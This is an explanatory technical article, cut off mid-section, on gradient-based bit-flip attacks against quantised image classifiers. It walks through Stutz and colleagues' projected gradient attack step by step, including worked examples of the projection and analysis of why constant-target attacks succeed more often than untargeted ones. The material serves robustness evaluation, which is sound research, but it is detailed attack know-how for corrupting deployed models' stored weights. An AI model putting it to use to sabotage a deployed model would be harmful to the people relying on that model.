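# Targeted and untargeted gradient attacks on neural network weights, and the effect of momentum and gradient normalisation

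## What it means to attack a network through its weights

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training sets the weights through repeated small corrections, until the function gives the right output for most of the training examples. A computer then keeps the weights in memory and reads them each time the network runs. A weight attack deliberately changes these stored numbers after training, without changing the network's inputs.

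An image classifier can have millions of weights, and an attacker who can change only a few hundred bits of memory has to find the ones that do the most damage. Attackers usually search for these bits using the gradient of a loss function. They can push the classifier towards one fixed class (a targeted attack) or towards any wrong answer (an untargeted attack). They can follow the current gradient alone or add momentum, updating with a decaying sum of past gradients. They can also normalise the gradient, for instance by dividing each layer's gradient by its largest absolute entry. In *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021) tried these settings on image classifiers and concluded that targeted attacks are usually easier to optimise and more effective, and that untargeted attacks need normalisation and momentum to succeed. Whether this holds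 more widely matters for measuring robustness, because an attack that gets stuck makes a fragile network look safe.

### From weights to a loss

A classifier f(x; w) has input x and weights w. The main network that Stutz and colleagues attacked has about 5.5 million weights and sorts the small colour pictures of CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, into ten classes. Its last layer, the logit layer, outputs one score per class, called a logit, which can be any real number. The network predicts the class with the highest logit.

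Picking the highest score is a jump from one answer to another, which gives a gradient nothing to work with. The softmax function is a smooth substitute. It turns logits z into positive numbers that add up to one:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax outputs are roughly 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the true class's output, so it is 0.41 if the true class is the first and 2.41 if it is the last. Because the outputs share a denominator, raising one lowers the others (*Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland*, 2024). An attacker can therefore cause a misclassification either by lowering the true class's output or by raising another's.

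The gradient with respect to the weights is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry is the rate at which the loss rises when that weight rises slightly and all the others stay put. For the logits the calculation is short. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), another textbook, gives the derivative as the softmax output minus the label:

∂L/∂zⱼ = pⱼ − yⱼ

Here yⱼ is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. In the example, with the first class true, the three derivatives are −0.335, 0.245 and 0.090. A weight in the logit layer multiplies one feature (an output of the layer before) and adds the product to one logit, so the weight's derivative is the logit's derivative times that feature. If the feature equals 2, the weight that feeds the second logit has a derivative of 0.49, and raising it by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.005. The chain rule gives the derivatives for earlier layers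 from the same differences, working backwards through the network.

Training repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the loss gradient from the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker who wants wrong answers can add that multiple to the weights instead, which increases the loss.

The loss depends on the input x as well as the weights w, and the better-known attacks on neural networks change x. They keep the weights fixed and add a small disturbance to a picture, often too faint for a person to notice, until the network misclassifies it. Bai, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits*, explain that an input attack modifies the test sample when the network runs, whereas a weight attack modifies the parameters of a model already in use. Rakin, He and colleagues (2020), in *T-BFA*, note that an input attacker usually has to design the noise for each input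 separately, while a weight attacker changes the model once and affects every ordinary input that follows. However, the same few changes have to work for all those inputs.

### A weight as eight bits

During training, weights are usually floating-point numbers, which can take very finely spaced values. To save memory and energy, engineers often quantise them for use, which means rounding each weight to one of a small number of levels and storing that level's index as an integer. Eight bits allow 256 levels.

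In a common version of the scheme, each layer has a step size Δ equal to its largest absolute weight divided by 127. The computer stores a weight w as the integer v nearest to w/Δ, and recovers an approximate weight by multiplying v by Δ. The bits encode v in two's complement, the standard way of writing signed integers:

v = −128·b₇ + 64·b₆ + 32·b₅ + 16·b₄ + 8·b₃ + 4·b₂ + 2·b₁ + b₀

Suppose the largest absolute weight in a layer is 0.635, so that Δ is 0.005. A weight of 0.1 becomes the integer 20, with the bit pattern 00010100. Flipping the lowest bit gives 21 and moves the weight to 0.105, which will rarely matter. Flipping the highest bit gives 20 − 128 = −108 and moves the weight to −0.54, a change of 0.64, which is slightly more than the largest absolute weight in the layer. Stutz and colleagues also use a more robust scheme with unsigned integers, in which the top bit counts +128 instead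 of −128, but flipping that bit still moves the weight by about half the available range.

In some networks a single such flip is enough. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) reports that flipping one carefully chosen sign bit in an 8-bit ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, caused a 99.4% loss of accuracy. But Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2025) report in *ObfusBFA* that fewer than 0.01% of bits are vulnerable and that random flips rarely affect a network's output.

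A gradient describes the effect of very small changes to the weights, and flipping a weight's top bit changes it by a large amount. The gradient can therefore suggest which flips an attacker should try, but it is sometimes misleading.

Stored bits flip in practice, and *BARE-AI* (2026) lists malicious attacks and hardware faults among the causes. The Hacker News (2025) reported that University of Toronto researchers had cut a model's accuracy from 80% to less than 1% by flipping bits in a graphics processor's memory.

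### What the attacker knows

An attacker needs a network's weights to compute gradients with respect to them, so most research on weight attacks makes the white-box assumption, under which the attacker knows the model in full. Stutz and colleagues assume the attacker has access to the network, its weights, its gradients and the quantisation scheme. The attacker may flip up to ε bits across all the weights, where ε is the bit budget, but at most one bit in any single weight. Rakin and colleagues also give the attacker the weights and gradients, along with part of the test data, but not the training data or the training settings.

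Few real attackers would know this much. Companies guard their weights as property, and Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Hands*, add that computing gradients is demanding, estimating that it takes about 68 gigabytes of memory for a language model with 8 billion parameters. Their own attack uses neither the victim's weights nor gradients. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, also drop the assumption that the attacker knows the weights, and note that most earlier attacks on quantised models rely on it.

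Evaluators accept the white-box assumption anyway because they want to know the worst case. The US standards institute NIST (2025) gives this as the main reason for studying white-box attacks, which test a system against the worst-case adversary and allow proposed defences to be evaluated fairly. Stutz and colleagues concede that an attacker could not really flip every bit they allow, but argue that a threat model slightly stronger than a real attacker makes sense when the aim is robustness. This reasoning seems sound if no choice of ε flips can break the network, because an attacker with less knowledge and the same budget then cannot break it either. But an experiment shows only that one particular search found no set of flips that breaks the network, which does not prove that none exists.

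### Three objectives, two of them called "targeted"

Let ŵ be the weights after the attack, xᵢ the examples the attacker uses, yᵢ their true labels, and L the cross-entropy loss.

An untargeted attack raises the loss on the true labels and accepts any wrong answer:

maximise Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ; ŵ), yᵢ)

A constant-target attack picks one class t and pushes every input towards it, whatever the input shows:

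minimise Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ; ŵ), t)

The formula no longer contains the true labels. In both problems, Stutz and colleagues allow at most ε flipped bits and at most one per weight.

A selective targeted attack redirects some inputs, the set A, and tries to keep the network correct on the rest, the set B:

minimise λ₁ Σ L(f(xᵢ; ŵ), t) over A + λ₂ Σ L(f(xᵢ; ŵ), yᵢ) over B

The positive numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two aims. Bai and colleagues use this general form with a cap on the number of flips, although they allow other losses in place of the cross-entropy in the first sum. The set A may contain a single input, such as one event that an intrusion detector should flag, or a whole class. For a whole class, Rakin and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that reads stop signs as high speed limits but every other sign correctly.

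Researchers call both the constant-target and the selective attack "targeted", often without mentioning the other meaning. Stutz and colleagues and Almalky and colleagues use the word for attacks that make the network assign every input to one class. Yan and colleagues and Abumandour and colleagues use it for attacks that mislead the network on specific inputs and preserve its accuracy elsewhere. Rakin and colleagues use it for both kinds. Their "N-to-1" attack is the constant-target attack, and their "stealthy 1-to-1" attack is selective. They also have a plain "1-to-1" attack, which redirects one class without constraining what happens to the others. This amounts to the selective formula with λ₂ set to zero.

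Because "targeted" has two meanings, some statements about targeted attacks seem to contradict each other. Bai and colleagues write that the targeted attack is more challenging than the untargeted one, while Stutz and colleagues find targeted attacks generally more effective. Both can be right, because the first statement is about selective attacks and the second is about constant-target attacks. A selective attacker has to break the network in one place and protect it everywhere else, and the two sums in the formula can pull the same weights in opposite directions. A constant-target attacker doesn't have to protect anything. We can therefore infer little about the difficulty of one kind of attack from evidence about the other, and the claim that targeted attacks get stuck less often concerns the constant-target kind.

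### Robust test error

The standard measure for untargeted and constant-target attacks is robust test error, the share of test examples that the network misclassifies after the attacker has changed its weights.

If an attack makes a network label every picture "truck", and the test set has ten classes of equal size, the network is right on the trucks and wrong on the other nine tenths of the pictures, so its error is 90%. Random guessing among the ten classes also gives 90% error on average, so the error alone cannot distinguish a network stuck on one class from one that guesses at random. With K classes of equal size, the error is 1 − 1/K, or 75% for four classes and 99.9% for a thousand.

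Reported figures differ slightly from 90% when the test examples are not evenly divided among the classes. Abumandour and colleagues, for instance, report a random-guess accuracy of 11.2% on their CIFAR-10 examples, or an error of 88.8%. Error can also exceed 90%, and would reach 100% if a network mislabelled every class, for example by classifying every cat as a dog. But that requires a different mistake for each class, whereas a constant output requires only that one logit always be the largest. Stutz and colleagues describe forcing a constant label as the "easiest" way to raise robust test error, which is the aim of a constant-target attack.

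Their measurements also indicate how much the choice of bits matters. The network with 5.5 million 8-bit weights has about 44 million bits. Flipping 0.5% of these at random, or about 220,000 bits, raised the error from about 4% to about 11% on average. Flipping 160 chosen bits in a network of the same type raised the error to 91%.

The result for random flips is an average over 50 random patterns, while the result for chosen flips is the worst from 80 restarts, which are fresh runs of the attack from new random starting points and with varied settings. The attack searched for flips on 100 examples, and the error was then measured on 9,000 others. Taking the worst run is right for a worst-case question, but it gives only a lower bound on the error, and the true worst case within the budget may be much worse. If every run stops at a poor local optimum, where the attack no longer improves although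 a much stronger one exists within the same budget, the robust test error comes out too low and the network appears sturdier than it is.

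## The projected gradient attack on quantised weights, step by step

Stutz and colleagues' attack is a form of projected gradient ascent. Each iteration takes a gradient step that raises the loss, ignoring the bit budget, and then projects the changed weights back to a nearby point within the budget. The method comes from attacks on inputs. It is harder to apply to stored weights because the memory can hold only integers and the budget counts flipped bits.

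### The constrained problem

Let v be the list of integers in memory before the attack and v̂ the list after it. The function Q rounds real-valued weights to integers, and Q⁻¹ turns integers back into weights. The Hamming distance d between two bit patterns is the number of positions in which they differ, so 00010100 and 00010101 are at distance one. With the limits on flips written out, the untargeted problem is:

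maximise Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ; Q⁻¹(v̂)), yᵢ)

subject to d(v̂, v) ≤ ε, and d(v̂ⱼ, vⱼ) ≤ 1 for every weight j

The constant-target problem has the same two constraints. The list v covers every layer, including the biases (constants that a layer adds to its outputs), so the attacker can flip bits in the biases too.

Stutz and colleagues allow only one flip per weight because this simplifies the projection. *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019), which introduced an earlier search for vulnerable bits, limits only the total Hamming distance over all layers. Allowing only one flip per weight probably weakens the attack very little. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight moves it by 128 steps. A second flip in the same weight adds at most 64 steps, whereas flipping the top bit of another weight moves that weight by 128.

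Even with the restriction, there are about 10⁹³⁸ ways to flip exactly 160 bits in the network with 5.5 million weights. That is too many to try, so the attack relies on the gradient.

### The loop

The attack works with the integers v̂, the de-quantised weights ŵ = Q⁻¹(v̂), and a separate floating-point copy u that collects the updates. It runs as follows:

1. Pick a random number of bits between 0 and ε, flip them in the clean integers (at most one per weight), de-quantise the result and copy it into u.
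2. Run the network on a fixed batch of examples with the weights ŵ and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to ŵ.
4. Add γg to u, where γ is the learning rate.
5. Round u to integers, which gives Q(u).
6. Project Q(u) onto the two constraints. The result is the new v̂.
7. Return to step 2 until T iterations are complete.

The attack can also normalise the gradient and add momentum before step 4. For a constant-target attack, step 4 subtracts γg.

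The attack keeps a floating-point copy of the weights, u, because of the rounding. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves its integer unchanged, so the derivative of the rounding function is zero almost everywhere, and so is a gradient taken through it. The attack instead computes the gradient at the de-quantised weights, as if they could vary freely, and applies it to u. With a quantisation step size Δ of 0.005, a weight exactly on a level has to move about 0.0025 before it rounds to a different integer. A single update may be smaller than that, but u can accumulate several.

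The pseudocode in the paper returns the weights from the last iteration. It is better to return the weights from the iteration with the highest loss on the batch, as the appendix describes, because a large bit flip can make the loss fall from one iteration to the next. This adds almost no computation, since step 2 already computes the loss.

Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2020), in *On Mitigating Random and Adversarial Bit Errors*, handled such falls in the loss more strictly in an earlier version of the attack, which used backtracking. After the projection, an extra forward pass checked whether the loss had risen. If it had not, the attack discarded the update and divided the learning rate by a constant greater than one. The later paper still mentions backtracking as an option, but the settings it lists for its evaluation vary momentum instead. Backtracking requires an extra forward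 pass and rejects any step that temporarily lowers the loss, even if that step leads towards a stronger attack.

### The projection

After step 5, far more than ε weights may have changed, and many of them may differ from their clean values in several bits. Ideally, the projection would find the permitted integers v′ whose weights are closest to the updated ones:

minimise ‖Q⁻¹(Q(u)) − Q⁻¹(v′)‖²

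subject to d(v′, v) ≤ ε, and d(v′ⱼ, vⱼ) ≤ 1 for every weight j

Stutz and colleagues first rank all weights by the absolute difference between their clean and updated values, keep the ε largest changes, and reset every other weight to its clean value. They then compare the clean and updated bit patterns of each weight they kept, and flip only the highest bit that differs.

The ranking compares changes in real-valued weights, not integers, so a layer's step size affects how highly its changes rank. A change of 60 steps is 0.30 in a layer where Δ is 0.005, but only 0.06 in a layer where Δ is 0.001. Stutz and colleagues observe that the first convolutional layer and the logit layer usually have much wider weight ranges than the others. An attack on all layers at once may therefore favour these two, although the size of a weight change is only a rough guide to the damage it does.

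The highest-bit rule always moves a weight in the direction of the update, but often by a very different amount. Suppose the highest differing bit is worth 2ᵏ steps. The bits below it are worth at most 2ᵏ − 1 steps together, so the update must have moved the weight by between 1 and 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 steps. The flip is therefore more than half as large as the update, and it can be up to 128 times as large, as when the update moves a weight from 0 to −1. In two's complement the pattern changes from 00000000 to 11111111, so the highest differing bit is the top one, and flipping it alone gives −128, the bottom of the weight's range. The attack makes this flip only if the weight's one-step change is among the ε largest.

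The two parts do not quite solve the minimisation problem, although Stutz and colleagues present them as a solution. In the example just given, the closest permitted value to −1 is 0, the clean value. The rule is better understood as a fast way to turn a direction into a bit flip. The discrepancy may even help the attacker, who wants a high loss and has no particular reason to stay close to the updated weights.

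### One iteration on four weights

This example uses a layer with four weights, a, b, c and d, and a budget of one flip. The step size is 0.005 and the integers are signed, as in the previous section's example. The gradient values are invented, and γ is 0.3.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean weight | 0.635 | 0.100 | −0.200 | 0.015 |
| Clean integer | 127 | 20 | −40 | 3 |
| Integer after one random flip | 127 | 20 | −40 | 11 |
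| Gradient | 0.2 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Floating-point weight after the update | 0.695 | −0.200 | −0.050 | 0.085 |
| Integer after rounding | 127 | −40 | −10 | 17 |
| Change from the clean integer, in steps | 0 | 60 | 30 | 14 |
| Integer after the projection | 127 | −108 | −40 | 3 |

The random start flips the bit worth 8 in weight d, raising d from 3 to 11. The network then runs with the weights 0.635, 0.100, −0.200 and 0.055, and the gradient at these weights gives the update. The update pushes weight a above 127, the top of the range. Stutz and colleagues specify in the 2020 paper that quantisation clips such values, so a stays at 127.

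Three weights now differ from their clean values, but the budget allows only one. Weight b has changed most, by 60 steps or 0.30, so the projection keeps it and resets c and d, which removes the random flip in d. The clean pattern of b is 00010100 and the updated pattern, for −40, is 11011000. They differ in four bits, including the top bit. Flipping only the top bit of the clean pattern gives −108, or a weight of −0.54, as in the previous section.

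The update lowered b by 0.30, but the projection left it 0.64 below its clean value. The rule again did not give the nearest permitted value, because −108 is 68 steps from −40, while flipping the bit worth 16 instead would have given 4, which is 44 steps away.

The next iteration starts from the floating-point copy u, which the paper treats in two ways. In the pseudocode, u accumulates updates and the projection does not change it, so b continues from −0.200 and c from −0.050. The formula in the text rounds u directly to get the network's weights, which keeps them within the budget only if the projection has already reset u. On that reading, b continues from −0.540 and c from −0.200.

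Whether u accumulates or is reset by the projection can change which weight is flipped. Suppose the next gradient is 0 for a and d, 0.2 for b and 1.0 for c. If u accumulates, b moves to −0.140 and c to 0.250, which are 48 and 90 steps from their clean values. The projection now keeps c, flips its top bit to give 88, and restores b. If the projection resets u, b moves to −0.480 and c to 0.100, which are 116 and 60 steps away, and the flip stays in b. Accumulation preserves the earlier movement of a weight that was narrowly rejected, so the weight can be selected later. Resetting favours weights that already have a flip, because a top-bit flip is a large change that is hard for other weights to exceed.

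### Where the attack starts

Stutz and colleagues choose the number of initial flips uniformly between 0 and ε, so on average a run starts with half its budget used. They give one reason against always starting with 0 flips and another against always starting with ε.

With no flips, the loss starts close to zero because the network is accurate and its average confidence on clean weights is about 97%. When the softmax output for the true class is 0.97, the loss is 0.03 and the derivative for the true class's logit is −0.03, compared with −0.335 in the earlier three-class example. Small logit derivatives produce small gradients in every layer, and a small update may not change any integer weight.

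However, a few random flips hardly change this. When Stutz and colleagues flipped 0.01% of the bits at random, or about 4,400, the average error rose only from 4.3% to 4.6%. Starting with 160 random flips should also leave the loss on most examples close to zero. The flips may matter more for making runs differ from one another. Because the batch is fixed, the flips are the only source of randomness in the loop, and without them every run with the same settings would follow the same path.

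Starting with all ε flips led to difficulties in the first few iterations. Stutz and colleagues don't explain why, but the ranking suggests a possible cause. Suppose the random flip in the toy layer had hit the top bit of d and turned 3 into −125. After the same update, d would be at −119, or 122 steps from its clean value, while b would be only 60 steps from its own. The projection would keep the useless random flip in d and discard the change in b made by the gradient update. One in eight random flips hits a top bit, and another one in eight hits the bit worth 64. If random flips fill the whole budget, useful changes have to displace them to take effect. A smaller random start leaves room for useful changes from the beginning.

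### Why the search gets stuck

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The permitted weights do not form a convex set. In the toy layer, an attacker may set b to −108 or c to 88, but the point halfway between these two options has b at −44 and c at 24, which changes two weights and exceeds the budget. The permitted values of a single weight are not convex either. Weight b may be 20 or −108, but not the midpoint, −44, because it differs from 20 in two bits.

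Projected gradient ascent is not guaranteed to approach the best point here, because the feasible set is not convex and the loss is not concave. With both conditions, small enough steps would approach the best point from any start. A neural network's loss has many local optima as a function of its weights, even when the weights can vary freely. The bit constraints also restrict the attack to jumping between isolated points. A small change in the ranking can move a flip from one weight to another and alter the network abruptly, while a much larger change in u may have no effect.

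Ranking weights by gradient can also miss some strong attacks. Two flips may do great damage together but almost none separately. Before either flip is made, the gradient can be small for both weights, so the ranking will leave both out. The toy layer has only 33 permitted settings, counting the clean one, so an attacker could test them all. In a real network, the attacker cannot check whether a better combination exists.

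The practical remedy is to restart the attack with a new set of random flips, which changes the gradient slightly and can therefore change the ranking and lead to a different optimum. Stutz and colleagues write that the attack remains very sensitive to its settings, especially the learning rate, and describe multiple restarts as key. Their 80 restarts vary the objective, the use of momentum and the layers under attack, as well as the random flips. Since a few hundred random flips barely alter the network, these other changes may contribute more than the random starting points.

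Other researchers have tried to make the discrete problem smoother. Bai and colleagues let each of V bits take any value between 0 and 1 during the search, and require the whole list b to lie on a sphere:

‖b − ½‖² = V/4

No coordinate between 0 and 1 can be further than ½ from the centre, so the sum of squared distances reaches V/4 only when every coordinate is exactly 0 or 1. The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) solves the new problem by giving each constraint its own copy of the variables and gradually forcing the copies to agree. Every step is now continuous, but the problem is still non-convex because the surface of a sphere, like the set of binary points, is not convex. *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (2021), which uses the same approach, notes that theory cannot guarantee convergence because gradient descent solves one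 of the steps only approximately, although the method converged well in the paper's experiments.

*BitHydra* (2025), an attack that makes language models produce needlessly long answers, also begins with ADMM. The result is only approximately binary, so a second stage chooses which bits to flip. It scores each candidate flip by the size of the weight change and the gradient, tries the highest-scoring ones individually, and selects the flip that lengthens the output most. The projected gradient attack doesn't need this stage because every iteration ends with integers that the memory could hold.

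### What an iteration costs

Stutz and colleagues report that their attack takes 0.15 to 0.2 seconds per iteration, whatever the value of ε. This makes sense because the forward and backward passes involve the whole network, and the projection compares all the weights whether it keeps 80 changes or 640. When they ran the method from *Bit-Flip Attack* on their networks, each iteration took one to two seconds and made five flips, so a larger budget meant a longer run.

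A run of 100 iterations of the projected gradient attack therefore takes 15 to 20 seconds, and 80 restarts against one network with one budget take roughly 20 to 27 minutes.

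## What a fixed target class does to the optimisation

The projected gradient attack computes each step from the gradient of the loss, so replacing the true labels with one fixed class changes every step. Stutz and colleagues found experimentally that their constant-target attack rarely got stuck, but they did not derive this from the loss. The derivations below are original, except for steps credited to a named paper. They use only the loss formulas and a few facts about the network, and how much each one matters in practice must be measured experimentally.

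### How hard one image pulls

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is the vector of softmax outputs, p, minus the label vector. The derivation in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) assumes only that the label is one-hot, so the formula also holds for a false label. Let e_y and e_t be the one-hot vectors for the true class and the target class. An untargeted attack increases the loss for the true class, whose logit gradient is p − e_y, and a constant-target attack decreases the loss for the target class, whose logit gradient is p − e_t.

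Suppose a network has three classes and gives 99% to the right one, the first, and 0.5% to each of the others. With the second class as the target, the two gradients are:

p − e_y = (−0.010, 0.005, 0.005), length 0.012

p − e_t = (0.990, −0.995, 0.005), length 1.40

The constant-target gradient is about 115 times as long as the untargeted gradient. As the network's confidence approaches 100%, the length of the untargeted gradient approaches zero, while that of the constant-target gradient approaches √2.

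A short logit gradient usually means a short weight gradient. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, rewrite the untargeted gradient for an image that the network still classifies correctly. They study attacks on inputs, but the same algebra holds for weights. With three classes in descending order of their logits, it gives:

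∇L = (1 − p₁)∇(z₂ − z₁) + (1 − p₁ − p₂)∇(z₃ − z₂)

At 99% confidence neither coefficient exceeds 0.01. The constant-target loss escapes this because it equals the true-label loss plus a gap between two logits:

L(target) = L(true) + z_y − z_t

On an accurate network, the true-label loss is close to zero and almost flat, so its gradient is small. A constant-target attack starts by reducing the logit gap z_y − z_t, whose gradient has no factor that shrinks as the network becomes more confident.

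Length alone is a weak explanation, though, because an attacker can compensate for a short gradient by raising the learning rate or changing the loss. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), which studies how training data influence a language model's predictions, compares cross-entropy with the negative log-odds, −log(p_y / (1 − p_y)). The two gradients point the same way, but the cross-entropy gradient has an extra factor of 1 − p_y. In the three-class example, the log-odds gradient is (−1, 0.5, 0.5), with a length of 1.22. So the vanishing gradient comes from cross-entropy, not from untargeted attacks in general. If untargeted attacks with the log-odds loss got stuck just as often, short gradients could not be the main cause.

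Rounding adds a smaller problem when the network is extremely confident in the true class. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) points out that standard implementations then return exactly zero for the true class's derivative, while the derivatives for the other classes stay positive. In 32-bit arithmetic, this happens once the other classes' softmax outputs sum to less than about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The lost derivative is equally small, so it can matter only if nearly every image in the batch is classified this confidently and the attacker scales up the remaining gradient.

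### Cancellation across a batch

An attack adds up the gradients of all the images in its batch. For example, a batch might contain one image from each of three classes, all classified correctly with 99% confidence, with the first class as the target.

| True class of the image | Untargeted gradient | Constant-target gradient |
|---|---|---|
| First | (−0.010, 0.005, 0.005) | (−0.010, 0.005, 0.005) |
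| Second | (0.005, −0.010, 0.005) | (−0.995, 0.990, 0.005) |
| Third | (0.005, 0.005, −0.010) | (−0.995, 0.005, 0.990) |
| Sum | (0, 0, 0) | (−2, 1, 1) |

Each logit has one output bias, so the sums in the last row are also the gradients for the biases. The untargeted attack gets no direction for the biases. The constant-target attack descends along (2, −1, −1), which raises the first bias and lowers the other two. The correct class's logit leads the others by ln(0.99/0.005), or about 5.29, so raising the first bias by slightly more than that is enough to make the network put all three images in the first class.

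The untargeted bias gradient for a class is the sum of its softmax outputs over the batch minus the number of images that belong to it. It is zero whenever the two are equal, even if the network is unsure about every image. A higher learning rate cannot help in that case, because it only multiplies a gradient of zero.

For weights in the logit layer, each image's gradient is also multiplied by the value of the weight's input feature. If a feature equals 2 on all three images, the untargeted gradients for its three weights again cancel, while the constant-target gradients are −4, 2 and 2. If the feature equals 2 on the second image and 0 on the others, the untargeted gradients are 0.01, −0.02 and 0.01. The untargeted attack therefore gets no gradient from features that all classes share and only a small one from features that distinguish them. This is a disadvantage for the attacker, because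 changing the weight of a shared feature affects every image at once.

Training makes the problem worse because it minimises the true-label loss, the same function that an untargeted attack maximises. If training had converged perfectly to a minimum, the gradient of this loss over the training images would be zero in every layer, and an untargeted attack on those images would start with no gradient to follow. Training does not minimise the constant-target loss, so there is no reason to expect its gradient to be zero at the same point.

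Real attacks are less symmetrical than this. Stutz and colleagues compute their attacks on 100 images that the network did not see in training, so the confidences vary and the classes need not balance exactly. The random initial flips also disturb the symmetry. A simple test would be to give the untargeted attack deliberately unbalanced batches. If it got stuck as often as before, cancellation would explain little of why it gets stuck.

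### A convex problem in the last layer

For an image with label c, true or false, the cross-entropy loss is:

L = log Σₖ exp(zₖ) − z_c

If the earlier layers stay fixed, every logit is a linear function of the logit layer's weights and biases. Moving these along a straight line changes the logits at constant rates dₖ, and the second derivative of the loss along that line is:

Σₖ pₖdₖ² − (Σₖ pₖdₖ)²

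This is the variance of a quantity that takes the value dₖ with probability pₖ, and a variance is never negative. The loss is therefore convex in the logit layer's weights, meaning it curves upwards or stays straight along every line. The loss summed over many images is also convex.

A constant-target attack minimises this convex function, so any local minimum over a convex set of weights is also a global one. An untargeted attack maximises a convex function, which can have a separate local maximum at every corner of the permitted set. The same three images show the difference when the attacker may change only the first bias, by up to 10 in either direction.

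| Change to the first bias | −10 | 0 | +10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-label loss, which the untargeted attack maximises | 5.42 | 0.03 | 9.44 |
| Constant-target loss, which the targeted attack minimises | 36.0 | 10.6 | 0.02 |
| Misclassified images | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The untargeted attack starts at a local minimum of its loss. If a random disturbance first lowers the bias slightly, the attack follows the gradient to a local maximum at −10, where the network misclassifies one image. This is a poor result, because at +10 the network misclassifies two. The slope of the constant-target loss has the same sign everywhere, so the constant-target attack reaches +10 from any starting value.

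This argument is weaker for stored bits, because the permitted weights form isolated points and a convex function can have several local minima on such a set. However, in the networks that Stutz and colleagues built, the features that enter the logit layer have passed through a ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Raising a weight that feeds the target's logit therefore lowers the constant-target loss on each image or leaves it unchanged. Raising a weight that feeds any other logit raises the loss or leaves it unchanged. So each weight in the logit layer has one helpful direction, and flipping other bits in that layer does not reverse it. The attacker still has to find the best ε flips.

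With the untargeted loss, the best direction for a weight can reverse during the attack. Raising a weight that feeds the first logit lowers the loss on images from the first class and increases it on the rest, and which effect is larger depends on the current predictions.

In the layers before the last, neither loss is convex in general. The logits depend on products of weights from successive layers, and a flip near the input changes many later features, which may raise the target's logit on some images and lower it on others. A constant-target attack on all layers can therefore get stuck too. The last-layer argument is still important because Stutz and colleagues report that attacking the logit layer alone is usually enough to cause a high error.

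Selective attacks are harder than constant-target attacks because each weight no longer has a single helpful direction to move in. Convexity doesn't explain the difference, since a positively weighted sum of cross-entropy losses is also convex.

If the convexity argument matters in practice, constant-target attacks on the logit layer with the same target and budget should reach similar losses from different random starts. However, the constant-target attack was less effective on one network that classifies handwritten digits, where it stayed below 1% error while the untargeted attack on the logit layer reached about 11%.

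An attack can be weak even when the search is easy, if it allows too few flips for its goal. With ten digits, an error of 11% is roughly what suppressing a single class would produce, and that probably takes fewer flips than making one class win on every image. Rakin and colleagues similarly say that an attacker interested in one source class would waste many flips by redirecting every class.

### When a higher loss is not a higher error

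Robust test error counts each wrong image once, however confident the mistake, but the true-label loss on an image has no upper limit. Consider two possible results of an untargeted attack on 100 images:

- Ten images have a loss of 50 each and the other 90 have a loss of 0.01. The total loss is about 501 and the error is 10%.
- Ninety images have a true-class probability of 1%, with a loss of 4.6 each, and the network remains certain and correct about the other ten. The total loss is about 414 and the error is 90%.

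The attack favours the first result. Returning the weights from the iteration with the highest loss doesn't help, because that rule also selects the first result.

A small enough constant-target loss can guarantee a high error. If an image is not assigned to the target class, the target's softmax output is at most one half, so the loss on that image is at least log 2, or about 0.69. The average loss can therefore approach zero only if every image is assigned to the target class. An average loss of 0.07 means that no more than about 10% of images are assigned to another class. With ten classes of equal size, the error on those images must then be at least about 80%.

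In the three-class example, the untargeted gradient for an image has a length of about 1.40 once the network is 99% confident in a wrong class, compared with 0.012 for an image that it classifies correctly with the same confidence. The attack therefore concentrates on images that the network already misclassifies. It may do so from the first step, because the main CIFAR-10 network of Stutz and colleagues misclassifies about 5% of images before any attack. Even if the gradients of 95 images classified correctly with 99% confidence all pointed in the same direction, their sum would have a length of 1.16, less than the gradient of one image misclassified with that confidence.

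In a constant-target attack, images already classified as the target class have small gradients, so the other images contribute most of the gradient sum. This suits an attacker who wants the network to assign the target class to every image.

A falling constant-target loss can also be misleading while it is far from zero. If the target's probability on an image rises from 10⁻⁸ to 0.4, the loss on that image drops from 18.4 to 0.9, but the prediction stays correct if the true class keeps the other 0.6. An attack that runs out of budget at this stage has greatly reduced its loss without increasing the error.

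Recording both the loss and the error of failed untargeted runs would help show why they failed. A high loss with a low error would suggest this mismatch. If both were low, the mismatch could not explain the failure, and short gradients or cancellation would be more likely causes.

### The "easiest" route to a high error

Stutz and colleagues say targeted attacks do better because forcing a constant label is the easiest way to reach a high error. This describes where strong attacks lie, but it doesn't explain why an untargeted search misses them. An untargeted attacker may choose the same flips, so with the same budget, the best possible untargeted attack must reach at least as high an error as the best constant-target attack. Any advantage of the constant target has to come from the search or from the mismatch between loss and error.

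The two accounts are compatible. Making the network predict the same label for every input may be the easiest way to cause high error, while small gradients, cancellation and competing local maxima make it hard for an untargeted attack to find this solution. If Stutz and colleagues are right that it is the easiest way, untargeted attacks that succeed should also end with nearly constant predictions, as the group observed with an earlier bit-search attack. Their explanation would be less likely if untargeted attacks reached 90% error with no more flips and with wrong answers spread evenly over the classes.

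## What gradient normalisation and momentum do to each step

An accurate network gives an untargeted attack a very short gradient at the start, and an attacker can lengthen it by rescaling it before each update. Stutz and colleagues do this separately in every layer l:

ĝ⁽ˡ⁾ = g⁽ˡ⁾ / ‖g⁽ˡ⁾‖∞

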